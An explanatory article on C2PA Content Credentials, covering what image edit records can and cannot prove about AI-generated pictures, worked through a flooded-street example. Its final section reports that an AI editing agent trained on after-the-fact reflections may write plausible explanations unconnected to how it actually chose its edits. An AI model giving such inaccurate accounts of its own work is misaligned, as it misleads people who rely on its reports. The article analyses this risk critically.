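# Can step-by-step edit records show where an AI-generated image came from and whether it is authentic?

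## What an edit record is and what it is asked to prove

An edit record is a structured list of the operations that people or programs performed on an image. It covers what made the image, what changed afterwards, which tool made each change and, in some systems, why. The record may be stored in the image file or in a separate database. It gives later viewers an account of the image's provenance, which is the file's history and who vouches for it. Authenticity is a separate matter of whether the image is what its publisher presents it as. A true history supports a judgement that an image is authentic but does not prove it.

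Viewers want such an account because they can no longer learn much about a picture by looking at it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review, notes that people can perform close to chance when telling generated faces from real ones. Many images that reach the public now also combine captured and generated material.

The main system in use is a standard from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its records are publicly known as Content Credentials. Some cameras, Adobe's editing programs and a number of AI image generators write them.

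### From file notes to signed histories

Image files carried descriptive notes well before C2PA existed. Cameras write EXIF data, such as the camera model and the time of the shot. News agencies and photographers use the IPTC format for captions and credits, and editing programs use the more general XMP format. Anyone can rewrite these notes. In Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues class EXIF and IPTC as "non-secure" metadata because no signature protects them, so a false date looks the same as a true one. C2PA (2025) also points out that the older formats offer no way to attribute a statement to whoever made it.

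Two projects tried to fix this. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which was building a way for creators to claim authorship and for audiences to examine a picture's history. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which came out of news production and attached signals to a story so that readers could tell whether anyone had altered it before it reached them. On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA to merge the two projects' technical work. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) said its purpose was to develop standards for certifying the source and history of media, to counter disinformation and online content fraud.

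A draft specification followed in September 2021, according to C2PA. In October 2023 Leica released the M11-P, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first consumer camera to sign its pictures. The coalition had more than 200 members by January 2025. Late in 2025, C2PA launched a conformance programme for products that read or write Content Credentials. Version 2.4 of the specification came out in April 2026.

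The promises in the specification are much more limited than those in the founding announcement. In the introduction to version 2.3, C2PA (2026) describes provenance as information that creators and editors may choose to disclose about how they made a file, how they changed it and what they changed. C2PA also repeats its guiding principle that the standard should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", only whether the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. In its plain-language explainer, the coalition goes further and disclaims any judgement on whether the data is "true". When it addresses whether a history can show that a picture depicts the truth, it answers that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

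Governments that recommend the technology describe it in the same modest way. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, compares the data to a nutrition label, which informs a decision but leaves it to the reader. But Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) complain in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, that promotional material and public statements by the standard's advocates have sometimes overstated what it delivers.

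### The basic tools

Three tools protect the record itself. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the exact bytes of a file. Changing even one byte changes the code, so a hash stored earlier can be used to detect any later alteration. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a piece of data, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It shows that the key holder signed the data and that the data has not changed since. A certificate is a small file in which an issuer vouches that a public key belongs to a particular company, product or device. Web browsers check the same kind of certificate when they open a secure site.

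In C2PA, software writes each statement about the image as an assertion. One assertion lists the operations, and another holds a hash of the image. The software then signs the whole bundle, which is called a manifest. A checking tool recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks up the certificate's issuer on its trust list of accepted issuers. The signer is usually the maker of the software or device, not the person who did the editing.

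*Public content provenance for organizations*, by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this kind of service to a notary, who confirms a person's identity, witnesses the signature and records the date. The comparison is helpful for identity but fits the contents of the record less well, because under C2PA the program that performs an edit commonly also writes and signs the entry, with no independent witness.

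The remaining tools work on the image itself. A watermark is an invisible signal added to the pixels that software can read later. A fingerprint is a short code computed from an image's appearance. The code stays similar after small changes to the image, so a search can match an altered copy to a stored original. A detector is software that estimates whether an image was generated or altered, using only the pixels and no record, and it can be wrong.

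### Three questions that people run together

Jia and colleagues write the history of a file as a sequence of operations, *H* = (*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ), and separate it from what a checker has, which is the pixels, any records that came with them and the surrounding context. Nobody who receives an image can inspect *H*. An edit record *R* is a set of statements about *H*, and a person relying on *R* may want to know any of three things.

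*Has the record changed since someone signed it?* This is a question of integrity, and a computer can answer it with hashes and signatures. It is the only one of the three questions on which the standard makes security claims. Golaszewski and colleagues count two such claims, that a proper checking tool can detect tampering with the credentials and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. A signer may leave part of the file outside the hash, so a clean result covers only the bytes that the signer chose to protect. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves out the GPS location. When the researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, a checking tool that C2PA lists as conforming accepted the file and displayed the false location.

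A signature does not establish that the statements in a record are true or complete. The record is true if every entry in *R* matches an operation in *H*, and complete if every operation in *H* has an entry in *R*. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a declarative system, meaning that a valid signature certifies that a particular key signed the data and that nobody has modified it since, but not that the declarations are correct. Young and colleagues likewise caution in their glossary that signed statements "may not be accurate", though nobody can alter them without breaking the signature.

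An edit record is weaker proof that no edits are missing, as C2PA concedes. Its explainer describes a picture that someone crops in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials and then opens in one that does. The record has no entry for the crop. C2PA says the next signer "implicitly attests" to it, and that viewers can still trust the picture based on that signer. This rule is reasonable for a newspaper that checks its own photographs, but it helps a stranger very little, because the stranger sees a valid record and can't tell that the crop happened. Jia and colleagues note that, more generally, an image can have a valid signed history that omits the event under dispute.

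An image is authentic if it shows what its publisher presents it as showing, which depends on the caption and the world as well as the file. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, which discusses the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) explains that a hash and a documented chain of custody can show that a file has not changed since investigators collected it, but not that it was authentic when someone first made or uploaded it. A wholly synthetic video may have a coherent history of upload and storage. Dashti also notes that a credential cannot prove that the event happened as represented, that the capturing device was trustworthy or that the item is complete in context. An unedited photograph of an old flood, posted as this morning's, would pass every check on its record and still mislead. Conversely, an AI-generated picture of a flood is authentic in this sense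 if a magazine prints it as an illustration and labels it as one.

The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. The specification's glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify "as not having been tampered with", which is a definition of integrity. The explainer describes a badge to show users that a picture and its provenance are "authentic and intact", and an ordinary reader could easily take that as a statement about the flood.

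None of the three questions can be answered from a missing record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a manifest as evidence when it is present but draws no conclusion from its absence. The NSA guidance gives ordinary reasons a file might lack one, including privacy and technical limits. Dashti points out that witnesses and victims in a conflict zone film with whatever phone they have, so a court that required credentials would lose their evidence.

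### A flooded street

Suppose someone asks an image model for a picture of a flooded street, then brightens the result in an editing program. They remove a passer-by from one side of the picture with generative fill, a tool that clears a selected area and has an AI model paint a replacement. The program stores the reason for this edit as "remove distracting passer-by". The user then crops the picture, exports it and posts it online.

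In this case *H* contains the generation, three edits, the export and whatever the website does to the file afterwards. The record will probably contain two manifests rather than one for each step. C2PA advises software to create manifests at significant events, such as a file's creation or its export from an editor, and as seldom as possible, because signing takes time and may need an online service. The image generator would sign once when it delivers the picture, and the editing program would sign once at export, listing the brightening, the removal and the crop in one manifest.

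A stranger who finds the post could learn something different from each step in a useful record. The generation entry matters most. If it is true, no camera recorded this scene, and the picture is not evidence that any street flooded. The stranger should also be able to learn which company's model made the image and when. The record may also include the prompt, since C2PA lets a manifest list the inputs to a generated image.

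The entry for the brightening should let the stranger conclude that the change affected light and tone and neither added nor removed an object. That is usually enough to disregard the change. A change that alters the intent or meaning of the content, which the specification calls an "editorial transformation", is harder to disregard. Brightening could qualify if it were strong enough to turn a night scene into a day scene. The stranger could not tell the two cases apart from the word "brightened" alone, and would need to know the amount of brightening or see the earlier version.

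The record has to show more for the removal. The stranger should be able to learn from it which part of the frame changed, that an AI model painted what is there now, and ideally what was there before. Neither the pixels nor a signature can confirm that the stated reason was the actual purpose, and "distracting" is also the editor's opinion. If the water reached only the passer-by's ankles, the figure was the only thing in the picture that showed how shallow the flood was. How much the removal matters depends on the claim being checked. It has no bearing on whether a camera took the picture, because the whole scene was already synthetic. If the user had started from a photograph, the same entry would mean that a real person had stood in that street and that the published version hides that fact.

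Cropping adds no pixels, but it can remove context, such as the dry pavement next to a puddle. An edit record should at least show viewers that the image was cropped, and ideally let them see the uncropped version. For the export step, viewers should be able to confirm that their file is the one the editing program signed and see whose certificate was used to sign it.

An intact, true and complete edit record does not guarantee that the picture's caption is true. A user could post an AI-generated picture with the words "our street this morning". The record is most useful in such a case, because its entry for the generation contradicts the caption. But a stranger who sees the post benefits only if the record is still attached when the picture reaches the website and the website shows it.

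### Three threats

Records most often fail because someone edits the image after it is signed. If they change and save the exported picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. A checking tool can then report that the file has changed since signing, but the mismatch doesn't show whether the change was a harmless re-save or a body painted into the water.

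Stripping removes the edit record, and it can happen without bad intent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes discard the manifest. The image of the flooded street then arrives with no history, and a checking tool gives the same result for it as for a photograph from a phone that never wrote a record.

Forgery replaces an image's true record with a false one, or adds a false record to an image that had none. Young and colleagues describe attacks that can pass off a generated image as a photograph or discredit a genuine one. In the first case, the generated image of a street is given a record naming a camera, and viewers take it for news. In the second, a genuine photograph of a flood is given a record naming an AI model, and an official whose flood barrier failed can cite that record to call the photograph a fake.

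## How one edit is written down

How much a stranger can learn about the image of the flooded street depends on how much the software recorded about each operation. C2PA calls the entry for one operation an action, and the list of these entries the actions assertion. Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, from May 2025, sets out the fields of an action, and C2PA's 2026 guidance still uses most of them. Only the action's name is required, so an entry can consist of the single term "cropped".

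### The fields of an entry

The name of an edit comes from a C2PA list or from the software maker's own vocabulary. Version 2.2 has 26 current C2PA names for operations on images, video, sound and documents. They include `cropped`, `resized`, `filtered`, `drawing` and `adjustedColor`, each with the prefix `c2pa.` in the file. A company can add more exact names of its own, such as one for a Gaussian blur. The name `unknown` means that something happened but the software can't specify what. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added names for proportional resizing and for markup.

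Some names also require a judgement about meaning. C2PA reserves `enhanced` for changes it calls non-editorial, such as sharpening or noise reduction, and uses `edited` for any change that would count as editorial. A program could record the brightening of the flooded street as `adjustedColor`, `enhanced` or `filtered`, but it has to choose one without being able to determine whether the change alters the picture's meaning. The name `removed` doesn't fit the removal of the passer-by, because it refers to taking out a separate file that someone placed in the picture earlier. One program could reasonably record that removal as `deleted` and another as `edited`.

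The `when` field holds the date and time of the action. The `softwareAgent` field names the program or device that performed it, and can also give its version and operating system. This field is useful when one program makes the edit and another signs the record, as when an editor sends a selected area to an AI model on a server. The format no longer has a standard field for the person who made the edit, because C2PA removed it in version 2.0.

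The `changes` field marks the region of interest, the part of the picture that the edit affected. Software can describe it as a rectangle, circle or polygon, in pixels or percentages. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026), a white paper that follows version 2.4 of the specification, has an example close to the flooded street. An AI tool removes a tree from the background of an image, and the entry marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 pixels high, with a note that a tree used to be there. A viewing program could draw that rectangle over the picture. C2PA recommends marking the region whenever AI changes only part of an image, but it lets software leave the field out because some editing tools don't work with clearly defined areas. If the field is missing, a checker has to assume that the edit could have changed anything in the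 frame.

Cropping an image after an edit can make the edit's recorded position wrong. Suppose the generated street is 1,536 pixels wide and the passer-by's left edge is 1,100 pixels from the left side of the frame. If the user crops 200 pixels off the left, that edge is only 900 pixels from the side. An overlay will land in the right place only if the program converts the position before it signs. Percentages, which C2PA prefers for pictures that may later be rescaled, don't solve the problem, because the edge moves from about 72% of the width to about 67%.

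The `parameters` field holds further details, and C2PA leaves most of its contents to software makers. Version 2.2 defines entries for linked input files, for the languages of a translation and for whether the user repeated an action with the same settings, though not how many times. It has no standard entry for how much an image was brightened or where it was cropped, so each company must define its own. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide to its open-source developer kit, shows a colour adjustment with an Adobe setting named `Contrast2012` and the value 26. Any program can read that value, but working out how much the contrast changed requires knowing Adobe's scale.

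A free-text `description` can supplement the name, as in C2PA's example of an `edited` entry with the description "Paintbrush tool". A `reason` field can hold a code for the purpose of the edit. The `related` field groups actions that belong together, usually because they happened at the same time. Software may put values that many entries share into a template, which a checking program has to merge with each entry to get the complete entry.

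### The first entry and the source type

In any C2PA manifest that covers new or changed content, the first action in the list must be `created` or `opened`, and the manifest may contain only one such action. Software writes `created` when the image is new, whether a camera captured it, a model generated it or a user started with a blank canvas. It writes `opened` when it starts from an existing file, and it must then link to that file. The rule still applies in version 2.4. A sample validation report in that version's companion document, C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*, lists a failure with the explanation "first action must be created or opened".

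The rule gives a checker a fixed starting point. In the flooded street example, the image generator's manifest begins with `created` and the editing program's begins with `opened`. If the editing program's manifest began with `created`, a checker could justifiably conclude that the picture originated there.

With `created`, software must also give a digital source type, which classifies how the material came about. Most values come from a vocabulary that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a news-industry body, maintains. These are the ones that matter most for AI images:

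| Source type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A trained model generated the material |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Generated material joins other media, for example when a model repaints one area |
| `compositeSynthetic` | A mix of several elements, at least one of them synthetic |
| `humanEdits` | One or more people changed the material with non-generative tools |
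| `digitalCapture` | A camera or other recording device captured it from life |

An `opened` action needs no source type, but each later action can have its own. A single record can therefore label the generation as AI, the brightening as a human edit and the repainting of the passer-by as AI. In the white paper, C2PA says that when someone modifies an existing image with generative AI, at least one of the later actions or linked files must have a source type that shows AI was used.

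The white paper's examples don't apply its rule consistently. In the tree example, the AI edit has the value `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. In another, a program opens an existing image and enhances it with AI, but the enhancement has the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, which the paper defines as an asset that a model created entirely, without pre-existing media as a primary input. A checker who applied that definition would wrongly conclude that the whole picture was synthetic, even though the `opened` entry just above shows that it started from another file.

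When a person edits an AI image with ordinary tools, the new manifest in the white paper's example has an `opened` action and an `edited` action with the source type `humanEdits`. Only the earlier manifest records that a model generated the image, so someone who read only the latest manifest would see a human edit and no mention of AI.

### Models, prompts and settings

A source type shows that a model was involved but not which one. To record more detail, C2PA has introduced an AI-disclosure assertion, which an action can link to through its parameters. Only the model type is mandatory. Software should also fill in the model's name, an identifier such as the address of its documentation, the model's scientific field and the level of human oversight ("prompt_guided" in one example) when it has that information.

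The model's name and identifier are the most useful of these fields to a checker, who can use them to find someone to ask. The oversight level is harder to use because it reduces everything a person did to one label, which the software maker assigns. Even the mandatory field is filled in inconsistently. One of the white paper's examples uses the word "diffusion", a family of image-generation methods, while another uses a code for a software library.

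Software can also record what the user fed into the model. C2PA calls these inputs ingredients, its term for the files and other material behind an image, and labels them `inputTo`. A text prompt is embedded in the manifest as text, with a type code that lets programs recognise it. A reference image gets its own entry, which must link to the image's manifest if it has one. Numerical settings go into a small data file. The white paper's sample has a random seed, a guidance scale of 7.5 (how strongly the prompt steers the result), 50 generation steps and the name of the scheduler, the routine that controls those steps. C2PA calls the complete set a generation recipe and recommends a separate entry for each part, including any negative prompt (what the model should avoid) and any mask that limits the edit to one area.

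The edit record can be ambiguous when a picture goes through several AI edits. C2PA requires a link from an `opened` action to the file it opened, but not between an `inputTo` ingredient, such as a prompt, and the action that used it. If a user runs generative fill twice with different prompts, the manifest may list both prompts and both edits without showing which prompt produced which edit. Well-designed software would add the links anyway.

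Prompts are also the part of the record that users have most reason to withhold. C2PA warns that they may contain personal information and advises software makers to get the author's consent before embedding them. A prompt for the flooded street might include a home address. A complete record can therefore conflict with the user's privacy, and a missing prompt isn't a sign that anyone is hiding something.

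### Where the list falls short of a log

*A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), C2PA's blog post about the white paper, says that a credential "can record each step in an asset's lifecycle". The format permits this but doesn't require software to record every step, and even a complete list may not show how the steps are related.

One gap is that the order of the list in C2PA version 2.2, apart from the rule about the first entry, is unspecified and doesn't imply the order in which the actions took place. One of its examples lists a filter from 09:40 before a crop from 09:30. Version 2.4 appears to leave the order open too, since an example in the companion document on the JSON format lists a 09:30 crop before a 09:00 filter.

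The order can affect the result. Call the three edits to the flooded street *b* for the brightening, *g* for the generative fill and *c* for the crop. They can occur in six orders. If the brightening treats every pixel in the same way, it makes no difference which of *b* and *c* comes first when one directly follows the other, because a crop only discards pixels:

*b*(*c*(*x*)) = *c*(*b*(*x*))

Moving generative fill before or after either of the other two edits can change the result, because the model fills the gap to match whatever surrounds it at that moment. The six possible orders can therefore produce four different pictures, and a record that only names the three edits would match all four.

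Times can help restore the order of edits, but software may leave them out, and C2PA describes `when` as a "non-trusted" time-stamp. The program writes the time and nobody else confirms it. C2PA also has a trusted time-stamp for the signature, issued by an outside authority. It shows that the signed list existed by a certain moment, so any listed edit that really happened was made before then. It doesn't show that the crop took place at 09:30 or that it came after the fill. C2PA's white paper lists `when` among the minimum fields for a newly generated AI image but adds no way to check it.

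An entry can also be valid without showing what changed. An `edited` entry with no region, description or parameters could mean that the user removed a speck of dust or a person. The names that C2PA added in version 2.3 help with resizing and markup, but the white paper still uses `edited` both for removing a tree with AI and for an unspecified change by a human. A checker can tell those two apart by their source type, but only the optional fields can distinguish `edited` entries with the same source type.

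The list may also be incomplete. A flag named `allActionsIncluded` lets the software state that it performed only the listed actions on the image. In version 2.2 the flag is optional, and if it is missing or false, a checker may assume that other edits happened. In version 2.3, C2PA began to recommend that every list set the flag to true or false. According to a comment in Google's (2026) published code for handling C2PA data, which follows version 2.4, software must now set the flag to conform. A program can meet this requirement by setting the flag to false, so the list may still be incomplete, but the change removes the ambiguity of a missing flag. It may take time to spread, as none of the sample lists in C2PA's July white paper includes the flag.

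Even "true" is only the software's statement about its own work between opening the file and signing the result, so it doesn't cover an earlier crop made in a program that ignores Content Credentials.

C2PA has a shortcut for checkers who only want to rule out meaningful edits. If a list of actions contains only publishing, re-encoding and repackaging, C2PA treats it as the signer's assertion that there has been no editorial change since the previous version. A news website that only shrinks photographs for phones could benefit from this rule. However, the rule in version 2.2 doesn't mention the completeness flag, so a cautious checker would also want that flag set to true.

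Finally, the signer may not vouch for the actions list. Software sorts its assertions into "created" ones, which C2PA attributes to the signer, and "gathered" ones, which came from somewhere else in the workflow, such as information that a person typed in. The signature protects both kinds from later changes, but the signer is responsible only for the created ones. C2PA allows an actions list to be in either group, so a checker has to look up which group it is in to judge who vouches for the removal of the passer-by.

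### Two records of the same picture

The two invented records below show the difference between what C2PA permits and what a checker would like. Both describe the flooded street truthfully. They include only the actions and their inputs. A real manifest would also contain hashes, a signature, full web addresses for the source types and proper links in place of the short labels.

This is about the least that the two programs could write while following the white paper and setting the completeness flag:

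```
MANIFEST 1 (image generator)
{
  "actions": [
    { "action": "c2pa.created",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
      "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Model" },
      "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" }
  ],
  "allActionsIncluded": false
}

MANIFEST 2 (editing program)
{
  "actions": [
    { "action": "c2pa.opened",
      "parameters": { "ingredients": ["image-1"] } },
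    { "action": "c2pa.edited",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:20:00Z",
      "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Editor" },
      "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" }
  ],
  "allActionsIncluded": false
}
```

The brightening and the crop have no entries, and the flag makes that acceptable. A fuller record aims to include everything that someone would need to repeat the work. Names that begin with `com.example` are fields that the editing program's maker had to invent:

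```
MANIFEST 1 (image generator)
{
  "actions": [
    { "action": "c2pa.created",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
      "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Model",
                         "version": "4.1" },
      "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
      "parameters": {
        "ingredients": ["prompt-1", "settings-1"],
        "relatedAssertions": ["c2pa.ai-disclosure"] } }
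  ],
  "allActionsIncluded": true
}
prompt-1:   "residential street under flood water, one passer-by"
settings-1: { "seed": 48213, "guidance_scale": 7.0,
              "num_inference_steps": 40,
              "scheduler": "example-scheduler",
              "width": 1536, "height": 1024 }
c2pa.ai-disclosure: { "modelType": "diffusion",
                      "modelName": "Example Image Model 4.1" }

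MANIFEST 2 (editing program)
{
  "actions": [
    { "action": "c2pa.opened",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:10:00Z",
      "softwareAgentIndex": 0,
      "parameters": { "ingredients": ["image-1"] } },
    { "action": "c2pa.adjustedColor",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:12:00Z",
      "softwareAgentIndex": 0,
      "digitalSourceType": "humanEdits",
      "parameters": { "com.example.step": 1,
                      "com.example.exposure": 0.4,
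                      "multipleInstances": false } },
    { "action": "c2pa.edited",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:15:00Z",
      "softwareAgentIndex": 1,
      "digitalSourceType": "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia",
      "description": "Passer-by replaced with generated background",
      "changes": [ { "region": [ {
          "type": "spatial",
          "shape": { "type": "rectangle", "unit": "pixel",
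                     "origin": { "x": 900, "y": 420 },
                     "width": 180, "height": 460 } } ] } ],
      "parameters": { "com.example.step": 2,
                      "ingredients": ["mask-2", "settings-2"] } },
    { "action": "c2pa.cropped",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:18:00Z",
      "softwareAgentIndex": 0,
      "parameters": { "com.example.step": 3,
                      "com.example.cropLeft": 200 } },
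    { "action": "c2pa.converted",
      "when": "2026-11-02T09:20:00Z",
      "softwareAgentIndex": 0,
      "parameters": { "com.example.step": 4,
                      "com.example.format": "JPEG",
                      "com.example.quality": 90 } }
  ],
  "softwareAgents": [
    { "name": "Example Editor", "version": "12.3" },
    { "name": "Example Fill Model", "version": "2.0" } ],
  "allActionsIncluded": true
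}
mask-2:     image of the selected area, before the crop
settings-2: { "seed": 9917, "num_inference_steps": 30 }
```

A checker who trusts both signers could draw these conclusions:

| Question | Minimal record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Did a camera take the picture? | No, a model generated it | No, a model generated it |
| What did the user ask for? | Unknown | The prompt and settings |
| Did the user brighten it? | Unknown | Yes, by 0.4 on the editor's own scale |
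| What did the AI edit change? | Unknown | It replaced a passer-by inside a marked rectangle |
| Did the user crop it? | Unknown | Yes, by 200 pixels on the left |
| In what order did the edits happen? | Unknown | Brightening, fill, crop, conversion |
| Could there be other edits? | Yes | The software states that there were none |

The minimal record is nearly as useful as the full one for checking the caption "our street this morning", because both include the generation entry. The extra detail matters for questions about what the picture shows. The minimal record wouldn't reveal that an earlier version of the picture had a person in it. This would be a worse problem if the user had started from a photograph. A checker would then know that a camera had captured a real scene and that AI had changed something in it, but not whether the change involved a raindrop on the lens or a body in the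 water. C2PA does recommend that the record include a thumbnail of the file that the editor opened, which might show the missing figure.

The full record also has limits. The step numbers help only a checker who knows what `com.example.step` means. Someone repeating the edits would also need the original image or a way to regenerate it, the same versions of the editor and both models, and the editor's definition of 0.4. Even then, the edits might not produce the same pixels. A dishonest program could also invent the prompt, the seed and the rectangle and still sign a valid record.

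### What software writes in practice

Developer documentation suggests that many real records will be closer to the minimal example, although it shows which fields software can fill, not how thoroughly any one product fills them.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide lists four standard properties of an action: the name, the source type, the software agent and the parameters. Only the name is mandatory. The list omits the time and the region of interest, so a developer who worked from it alone would leave both out. The open-source C2PA library may well support them, since its published code (*c2pa 0.79.4* on docs.rs) imports components for dates and regions. The guide's sample entry for an image generator has a `created` action, the source type and the name of the tool, but no prompt, seed or model version. Its example of a contrast adjustment uses the action name `color_adjustments`,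 which C2PA had replaced with `adjustedColor` by version 2.2.

Google's code is more up to date and includes the completeness flag and the links that an AI disclosure needs. Its definition of an action has fields for a description, a reason, related actions and parameters, but none for the time of an edit or the region that changed. A program that used this definition unchanged could record that AI had edited the flooded street and describe the change in words. It couldn't record the edited region in the standard field, so a viewing program would have no region to draw over the picture.

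By default, the developer kit treats the hash of the image as a created assertion and everything else as gathered. The Content Authenticity Initiative advises developers to mark the actions that their own software performed as created. A company that overlooked this advice would sign a valid list of edits without taking responsibility for any of them.

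## What a stated reason adds

In the flooded street example, the editing program stores the reason "remove distracting passer-by" with one edit. A stranger who reads it will probably assume the edit was meant to tidy the image. Whether that assumption is safe depends on who supplied the reason and whether anything else in the record could contradict it.

### The reason field in C2PA

Software may attach a `reason` to any action, but the field is required only for redactions. A redaction removes an assertion from an earlier manifest, such as one that gives the photographer's location. Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification defines only four standard reasons. They cover the redaction of personal information, invalid data, trade secrets and confidential government information, so none of them explains why the image itself was edited.

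A company can define its own reason, but only as a code with dots between its parts and no spaces. It could write `com.example.distraction` but not "Remove distracting passer-by", so viewers would need a readable label from the company to understand the code. Version 2.2 also spells the standard trade-secret value with a hyphen in its text and without one in its formal schema, so two programs could both follow the document and write different codes. Sample code for the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer kit uses the field in the same narrow way, setting a reason for a redaction and naming the same four values.

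The purpose of a visual edit is more likely to appear in a free-text description. In the white paper's tree example, C2PA puts the purpose, "to remove unwanted content", in the description of the marked region. A checker with the earlier picture could confirm that a tree had stood there, but "unwanted", like "distracting", is the editor's opinion.

Another C2PA example, in version 2.3, marks a man's eyes as changed throughout a video, with the description "made sure he looks like he was sleeping during the entire meeting". The example may be a joke, but it shows how much a stated purpose can reveal. Without the description, a viewer would learn only that someone had changed the eyes, which is also true of a red-eye correction. But few people who want to deceive viewers will state their purpose so frankly.

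The format gives only limited information about who supplied a reason. Software can label the contents of an assertion as coming from the signer or from "human entry", among other sources. The label covers the whole assertion, so it cannot distinguish a setting the program measured from a purpose the user typed if both are in the same list of actions. A developer could put typed reasons in a separate list. C2PA once had separate labels for identified and anonymous people, but it deprecated both in version 2.0.

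### Three kinds of reason

A stated reason can be a user's instruction, an AI editing agent's explanation of its own step, or a human editor's declared purpose. Each is evidence of something different.

| Kind of reason | Example | Evidence of | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | "Remove the person on the right" | What the user asked for | Why they wanted it, and whether the model did anything else |
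| AI agent's explanation | "The figure draws attention away from the street, so I will remove it" | What the model wrote about the step | What caused the model to make the edit |
| Human editor's purpose | "Remove distracting passer-by" | What someone was willing to state | Whether it was the real purpose, or the only one |

An instruction stored word for word, as C2PA allows for prompts, is the strongest evidence of the three because the user gave it before the edit and the model acted on it. But most instructions don't state a purpose. A user might write "Remove the person on the right" to reduce clutter or to make the flood look deeper. The instruction also doesn't fully determine the result, since the model generates what fills the gap.

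In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), Sahni, Dierk and colleagues at Columbia University and Adobe Research examined how editors see this division of labour. They built an image editor called Roop, which suggests AI edits for parts of a picture and lets users paint over an area and request their own change. Roop stores the exchanges behind each edit by image region. Twenty people, recruited at a large software company, edited one image with AI suggestions and another without them. They then marked which parts of the image edited with suggestions they considered their own decisions, the AI's or shared, before seeing Roop's heat map of the recorded activity.

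Roop scored each region *i* by adding up what the user had done there:

*c*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ + *V*ᵢ + *M*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

*T* is the number of chat messages from the user, *V* the number of suggestions they previewed and *M* the number of times they asked for similar ones. *R* is 1 if the user rejected a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and *A* is 1 if they applied one and 0 otherwise. The heat map then ranked the regions within the session. Areas painted over by the user automatically received the highest value.

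Participants often accepted that the record was accurate but disagreed with what it implied. Eleven of the 20 said that they had chosen a change but the AI had chosen how it looked. One had asked for zombies with no particular kind in mind. Another had chosen to add a lei, a Hawaiian garland, but the AI chose the flowers. The amount of activity was no better a guide to whom participants credited. Two participants described similar effort in redirecting the AI's edits to a street. One felt that they had done "the heavy lifting", while the other gave up, accepted the AI's road and credited the AI with it.

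Fourteen participants gave themselves less credit for the creative decisions when the AI suggested edits, and the median rating fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale. The two sessions also differed in their images and goals, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result is a reason for edit records to note who proposed an edit as well as who approved it. If an AI model suggested removing the passer-by and the user clicked "apply", the stated reason, "distracting", may have come from the model.

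Sahni and colleagues recommend that software keep creators' explanations next to the recorded events but clearly separate from them. Their study was small, used short tasks and did not test whether such explanations help viewers. They also could not verify that participants held their stated intentions before voicing them in the editor. The same doubt applies to any purpose a human editor declares, because people can give a reason after the fact, leave out a second one or choose the most respectable of several.

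### AI agents that explain their edits

In an AI editing agent, a model plans a series of edits and calls tools to carry them out. Several recent agents produce much of the information a detailed edit record would need. *JarvisArt* (2025) describes an agent that can use more than 200 operations in Adobe's Lightroom photo editor and shows the user its planning and tool calls.

*JarvisEvo* (2025), from Tencent Hunyuan and Xiamen University, sets out a fuller log. Given an image *I* and a request *Q*, the agent produces this sequence:

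(*I*, *Q*); [*C*₀, *T*₀, *O*₀], …, [*C*ₜ, *S*]

In each round, the model writes its reasoning *C* and a tool call *T* with settings, and the software runs the tool and adds the resulting image *O*. After the last round, the model evaluates its own work in *S*. For the flooded street, *C* could contain a sentence about the dim light, *T* could contain the exact exposure setting, and *O* could be the brightened picture. A checker could compare all three, which the usual C2PA entry doesn't allow.

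The agent looks at each intermediate image because earlier systems often didn't. According to *JarvisEvo*, an agent that reasons only in text looks at the picture only once, at the start, and then describes edits without comparing them with the results. Its description can then differ from the actual edit. Looking at the results should help an agent notice a failed edit, but it doesn't establish that the written reasoning determined the choice of tool or setting.

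The training method doesn't establish this either. During reinforcement learning, the editor's reward is the sum of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(tool accuracy) + *R*(preference)

The format score checks the output's structure, the tool score checks the tool's name and settings, and the preference score compares the agent's ratings of several attempts at the same request. None of them measures whether the reasoning fits the tool call, so an agent could get full scores with a correct edit and an irrelevant explanation.

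A later training stage separates the explanation from the edit even further. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the original image, the request, a worse result and a better one, and asked it to write a reflection. They placed this reflection before the tool settings that had produced the better image and trained JarvisEvo on about 5,000 such sequences. Gemini wrote each reflection after both images existed, although in the sequence it seems to lead to the corrected edit. An agent trained on these examples may learn to write plausible explanations without relying on them to choose its settings.

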